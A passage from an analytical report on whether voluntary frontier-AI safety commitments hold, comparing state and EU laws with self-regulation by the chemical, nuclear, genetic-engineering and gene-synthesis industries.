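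The body's independence is a harder problem. Its scientific advisers may reportedly include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both are experts, but Barnes would advise a body that decides who qualifies to do METR's work. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Giving smaller developers and outsiders seats on the board would partly address his criticism.

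The Authority does not appear to have launched or published any rules yet. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that design choices would determine whether a regulator of this type worked. So far, the companies have described its tasks in much more detail than its powers.

### When a promise becomes a duty

Legislatures can make developers' commitments legally enforceable, which a convener can't. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer commits in its framework to testing every new model for biological risk and then skips one, the state can seek a fine. The developer can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

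New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. The audits would address the main weakness of requiring a company to follow its own framework, which is that a state can't fine the company for skipping a test if nobody outside knows it was skipped.

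The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it sets out ways for developers to meet their binding duties under the AI Act. A developer that declines to sign must show in some other way that it complies. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. By comparison, California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

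In 2023, a developer that broke an ambitious pledge risked only embarrassment, but under SB 53 it could be fined for breaking any specific clause in its framework. Companies may respond by writing vaguer frameworks unless the law also sets minimum contents. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover but, like the Seoul commitments, leaves the thresholds largely to the developer.

### Whether promises prepare law or delay it

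METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) said that voluntary commitments would probably be insufficient and described such policies as a first step. Anthropic now credits these policies with helping to inform the laws in California and New York and the EU Code, and GovAI also calls the companies' frameworks a foundation for those rules. The timing fits this account, since several developers had frameworks by 2024 and a legislator in 2025 could require something that companies had already shown to be practicable. Legislators might have acted without the frameworks, but they would have had fewer working examples to copy.

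Khan thinks self-policing mainly gives companies time. She compares the Accord to the period a decade ago when social media companies offered to police themselves, and she wants Congress to legislate. Federal policy partly supports her view. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic wrote in February that safety discussions had not yet made meaningful progress at the federal level, more than two years after the first White House commitments.

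AI Central instead complains that the signatories are writing the future law themselves. If the Accord's measures became law, smaller competitors would have to build the safety teams and board oversight that the leading developers already have. This gives legislators a good reason to consult other companies and exempt small ones, but a weaker reason to reject an audit requirement, since the leaders' models most need an audit.

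Developers' promises seem to have prepared the way for laws where legislators already wanted to act, as in California and Brussels, and to have taken the place of laws where the government did not, as in Washington. To keep promises from replacing law, a convener could put an expiry date in the text. If the promises lapsed after two years, the government would have to renew them publicly, replace them with a law, or admit that it had neither promises nor a law.

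## Which voluntary arrangements held in other industries

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would lack the federal law that gives FINRA its power over brokers. Other industries have tried to police themselves with little legal force, and some have decades of results. Chemical companies, nuclear plant operators, genetic engineers and makers of synthetic genes all promised precautions that no court would enforce, and some kept their promises much better than others.

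### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In polls, people who didn't live near a plant made no distinction between chemical companies, so an accident at one company hurt careful companies too. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

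The main American chemical trade association introduced Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and required every member to adopt it. The program consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required activities but set no targets for results. For example, a company promised an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by no stated amount, so it could comply by using less paper in its offices.

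Under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The industry association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme's codes, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that it had never done so. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

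King and Lenox compared members of the programme with non-members, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the programme's own reports. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the normal level for a plant of its size and type.

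Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. But that test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The safest conclusion is that they found no sign that membership reduced pollution.

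Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half. In one of King and Lenox's estimates, the annual rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

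Later research makes the programme look worse on pollution and better on accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

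Companies in the programme probably kept their promise on safety and neglected the one on emissions because safety also served their own interests. An explosion stops production, injures staff and makes the news, while a few extra tonnes of emissions appear only in a government database. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, also suggest that safety precautions are in every plant's own interest. They found no significant benefit for members between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

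### What outside certification added

Critics had complained for years that nobody checked the members' claims. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues' 2014 paper, 58% responded, and only 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced peer review in 1996, but when the group repeated its calls two years later, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to share the required information.

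From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside body and renew it every three years, which let researchers compare members with non-members before and after the requirement began. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. An unpublished draft from 2013 had reported a fall in pollution, but the 2019 article did not repeat that finding.

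Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But the certificate covered a company's management system, and a company can have an orderly system for meeting unambitious targets. The White House Accord could have the same problem, because its auditors are asked to check whether controls operate "as intended".

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how utilities that had each behaved like an "island unto itself" came to depend on one another's safety. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

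The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry in 2011, gave the most detailed account of its methods. There were then 26 utilities operating 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest were staff from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant and one or two more on the report.

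INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it there. A 5 means a shutdown, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes one chief executive who called INPO "80 percent more serious" than any other organisation he was involved with.

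The utilities also own a mutual company that insures them against damage to their plants and charges less for sites with good grades. The insurer requires each utility to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight. If a utility left INPO, the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing its coverage, though no utility had tested this by 2011.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also backs INPO. The two meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care faced no comparable risk that its association would call in a regulator that could close its plant.

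At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from the industry led to a change in management only after the regulator closed the plant. From December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reported pervasive safety problems there, including staff asleep at work. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the utility's response didn't satisfy it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered a shutdown. When the utility submitted a plan to restart, an INPO panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

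The nuclear industry has performed well since then. American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The NRC (2026) placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top performance category for 2025.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there is no group of non-members for comparison, and the NRC inspected the same plants throughout. A reactor that runs more also earns more, which gave utilities another reason to improve. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The public can't judge, because INPO doesn't publish the grades.

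### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a committee of leading researchers under the biochemist Paul Berg asked laboratories worldwide to suspend the most dangerous experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses and changes that made bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* adds that the committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory body and draft guidelines.

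Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to lift the moratorium. They concluded, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. There is no well-known case of a laboratory breaking the moratorium.

The promise held even though the laboratories were competing for discoveries and nobody inspected them. Scientists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, so a laboratory that secretly did a banned experiment would have had to keep the result secret or admit the breach to the colleagues who reviewed its papers and grant applications. Laboratories also gave up little, because the promise covered a few kinds of experiment for less than a year. The researchers who asked for it included some of those best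 placed to do the work.

Money already complicated the Asilomar talks, because Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique before they began. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that one person who knew about the application kept quiet because the news would probably have wrecked the talks. The patent eventually earned about $255 million. Participants might have trusted each other less if they had known that some of them stood to profit from an early end to the moratorium.

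The voluntary phase was short. In the summer of 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that drew on the principles agreed at Asilomar. They were not law and did not bind companies that paid for their own research, but university laboratories had to follow them to get NIH money. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts that on the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban covering both Harvard and MIT. Scientists who disliked the guidelines therefore had reason to fear something stricter.

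The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear. This doesn't prove the precautions prevented an accident, since the experiments may have been fairly safe all along. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) take the history of the guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. It is decent evidence that scientists can keep a brief promise that a funder soon takes over, but weaker evidence that they can keep one that has to last on its own.

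### Companies that sell synthetic genes

Laboratories can now order genes online, and someone could order parts of a deadly virus this way. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a shared screening protocol. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and keep records. The consortium now has dozens of members and has said that they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

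A member that breaks the screening protocol can lose its membership but can still sell genes. Companies that never joined can sell them too, without paying for screening. As an invented example, suppose a gene sells for $100 and costs $90 to make. If software flags 2% of orders, and a biologist earning $75 an hour spends two hours on each flagged order, screening adds an average of $3 to the cost of an order. A member's profit falls from $10 to $7, while a non-member could charge $97 and make the same $7. Most customers are harmless researchers who gain nothing directly from screening, so they may prefer a cheaper or faster seller.

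Non-members also undermine the purpose of the promise. An arrangement that covers 80% of capacity removes less than 80% of the risk, because a malicious customer needs only one willing seller and would probably pay extra to avoid the questions.

There is no evidence on the results of DNA synthesis screening comparable to the studies of Responsible Care. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 DNA synthesis providers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Because the fragments were disguised, a company could have screened the order as promised and still missed them, so the test is better evidence of the quality of screening than of whether companies kept their word.

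Customers could change these incentives. In 2024 the US government drew up a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, though a presidential order in May 2025 called for its revision. Such a rule would work much as the NIH guidelines did, because sellers that didn't screen would lose federally funded customers.

### Conditions that recur

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Genetic engineering | Gene synthesis |
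|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number taking part | 130 to 160 companies in the 1990s | 26 utilities in 2010 | A few leading laboratories, then about 150 scientists at Asilomar | 5 companies, later dozens |
| Visibility of a breach | Low for emissions, high for explosions | High for inspectors and other utilities | High once a laboratory published | Low unless someone tests the seller |
| Shared harm from one accident | High | Very high | High, with a local ban possible | High |
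| Outside inspection | None at first; certifiers from 2005 | INPO every two years, plus the regulator | None during the moratorium | Not routine |
| Cost of exclusion | Low | Very high, because of insurance | High once grants depended on compliance | Low |
| Regulator in reserve | Not for the codes | Yes, with power to close a plant | The NIH, through its grants | Weak |
| Did the promise hold? | Not on pollution; probably on accidents in the early years | Largely | Yes, for a short time | Unclear |

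All four industries faced shared harm, so it can help explain why competitors made promises but not why only some kept them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when the whole industry suffers from a failure, each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

Outside inspection doesn't distinguish the arrangements that worked from those that failed either. The moratorium held without inspectors because publication would have exposed a breach, while certification made no measurable difference to chemical companies. The arrangements that held had a way to discover breaches and someone who could penalize them. INPO's grades went to an insurer and, if the problem was serious, to a regulator. A biologist's paper reached the people who decided on the next grant.

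Andrew King reached a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He lists three conditions: pressure from campaign groups or a threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. The Chemical Manufacturers Association held thousands of meetings a year, so a forum is not enough by itself.

Four cases can't show which condition matters most. If each of the six conditions in the table is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and these industries cover at most four. Nuclear power had several advantages at once, so nobody can tell whether INPO would have worked with the insurer but without the regulator. The best evidence comes from within the chemical industry, where the same programme seems to have done better on accidents than on emissions. That comparison holds the companies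 constant, though it still depends on the economists' corrections for which companies joined.

Two failures described by the National Commission support the case for a regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman ended in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities avoided federal rules on coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The first case is also a warning about regulators, because the SEC had delegated risk assessment to the banks it oversaw.

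### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

Frontier AI has fewer leading companies than any of these industries had when its arrangement was at full size. The six signatories of the White House Accord are easily few enough to meet privately, as INPO's members do. They also share some of the harm from an accident, because a disaster caused by one developer's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them. They share less of the harm from small incidents. A customer who loses confidence in one chatbot can switch to a rival, whereas people frightened by Three Mile Island did not distinguish much between utilities.

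The commercial reward for being ahead is a much larger obstacle. King and Lenox note that regulation reduced economic competition between nuclear utilities, so a plant that closed for repairs didn't lose its market to another. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks, so it has more to gain from cheating on a commitment.

Competition also makes it harder for AI developers to copy INPO's inspections. Up to two-thirds of an INPO team come from other utilities, which works because utilities run similar plants and keep few secrets from each other. When the National Commission considered a similar body for oil, a federal official warned that companies might not want inspectors to see proprietary technology. OpenAI would have far more reason to object to a Google engineer on its inspection team. Developers would need inspectors who don't work for rivals, such as METR's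 staff, but there are few of them. METR has six people inside Anthropic, while INPO sends about 20 to a single plant.

Speed is another difference. A developer can release several models in the two years between INPO inspections, and the Peach Bottom case lasted longer than that. Rapid progress doesn't rule out restraint. Grace notes in her study of Asilomar that genetic engineering was only a few years old and progressing quickly when scientists paused part of it. But their pause was narrow and brief, and a scientist who broke it would have had to publish the work to get credit. A developer can train a forbidden model in secret and still benefit by using it to write better software.

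AI looks more like gene synthesis than nuclear power in its exposure to foreign competition. An AI developer can lose customers to a Chinese model, while an American utility doesn't lose them to a reactor in China. A criminal can also choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. The Asilomar meeting was international, and other countries adopted guidelines similar to those of the NIH. Since 2025, by contrast, Chinese and American AI developers have mostly made their promises in separate texts.

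Frontier developers also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must license a nuclear plant before it can operate. An AI company needs no licence to train or sell a model. California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the fines are small for the largest companies. Developers also have no mutual insurer that could raise their premiums after a bad inspection.

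The planned Standards Authority could create some of these pressures by contract, for instance if large customers agreed to buy only from members in good standing. It would also need to stay out of lobbying. The National Commission found that the American Petroleum Institute, which both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards, had drifted towards what an industry representative called the "lowest common denominator". The Commission recommended that any safety body for the oil industry be separate from the Institute.

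Some AI promises resemble the successful cases more than others. A promise to publish a model card on release day is like the moratorium, because rivals can see a breach as soon as the product appears. A promise to monitor every internal AI agent is more like a promise to cut emissions, because a company can neglect it for years without a visible accident. Developers' record since 2023 shows a similar split between these two kinds of promise. For internal work, certifying that a company has a management system would probably add as little as it did in the chemical industry, unless inspectors also measured results and someone outside the company could act on them.
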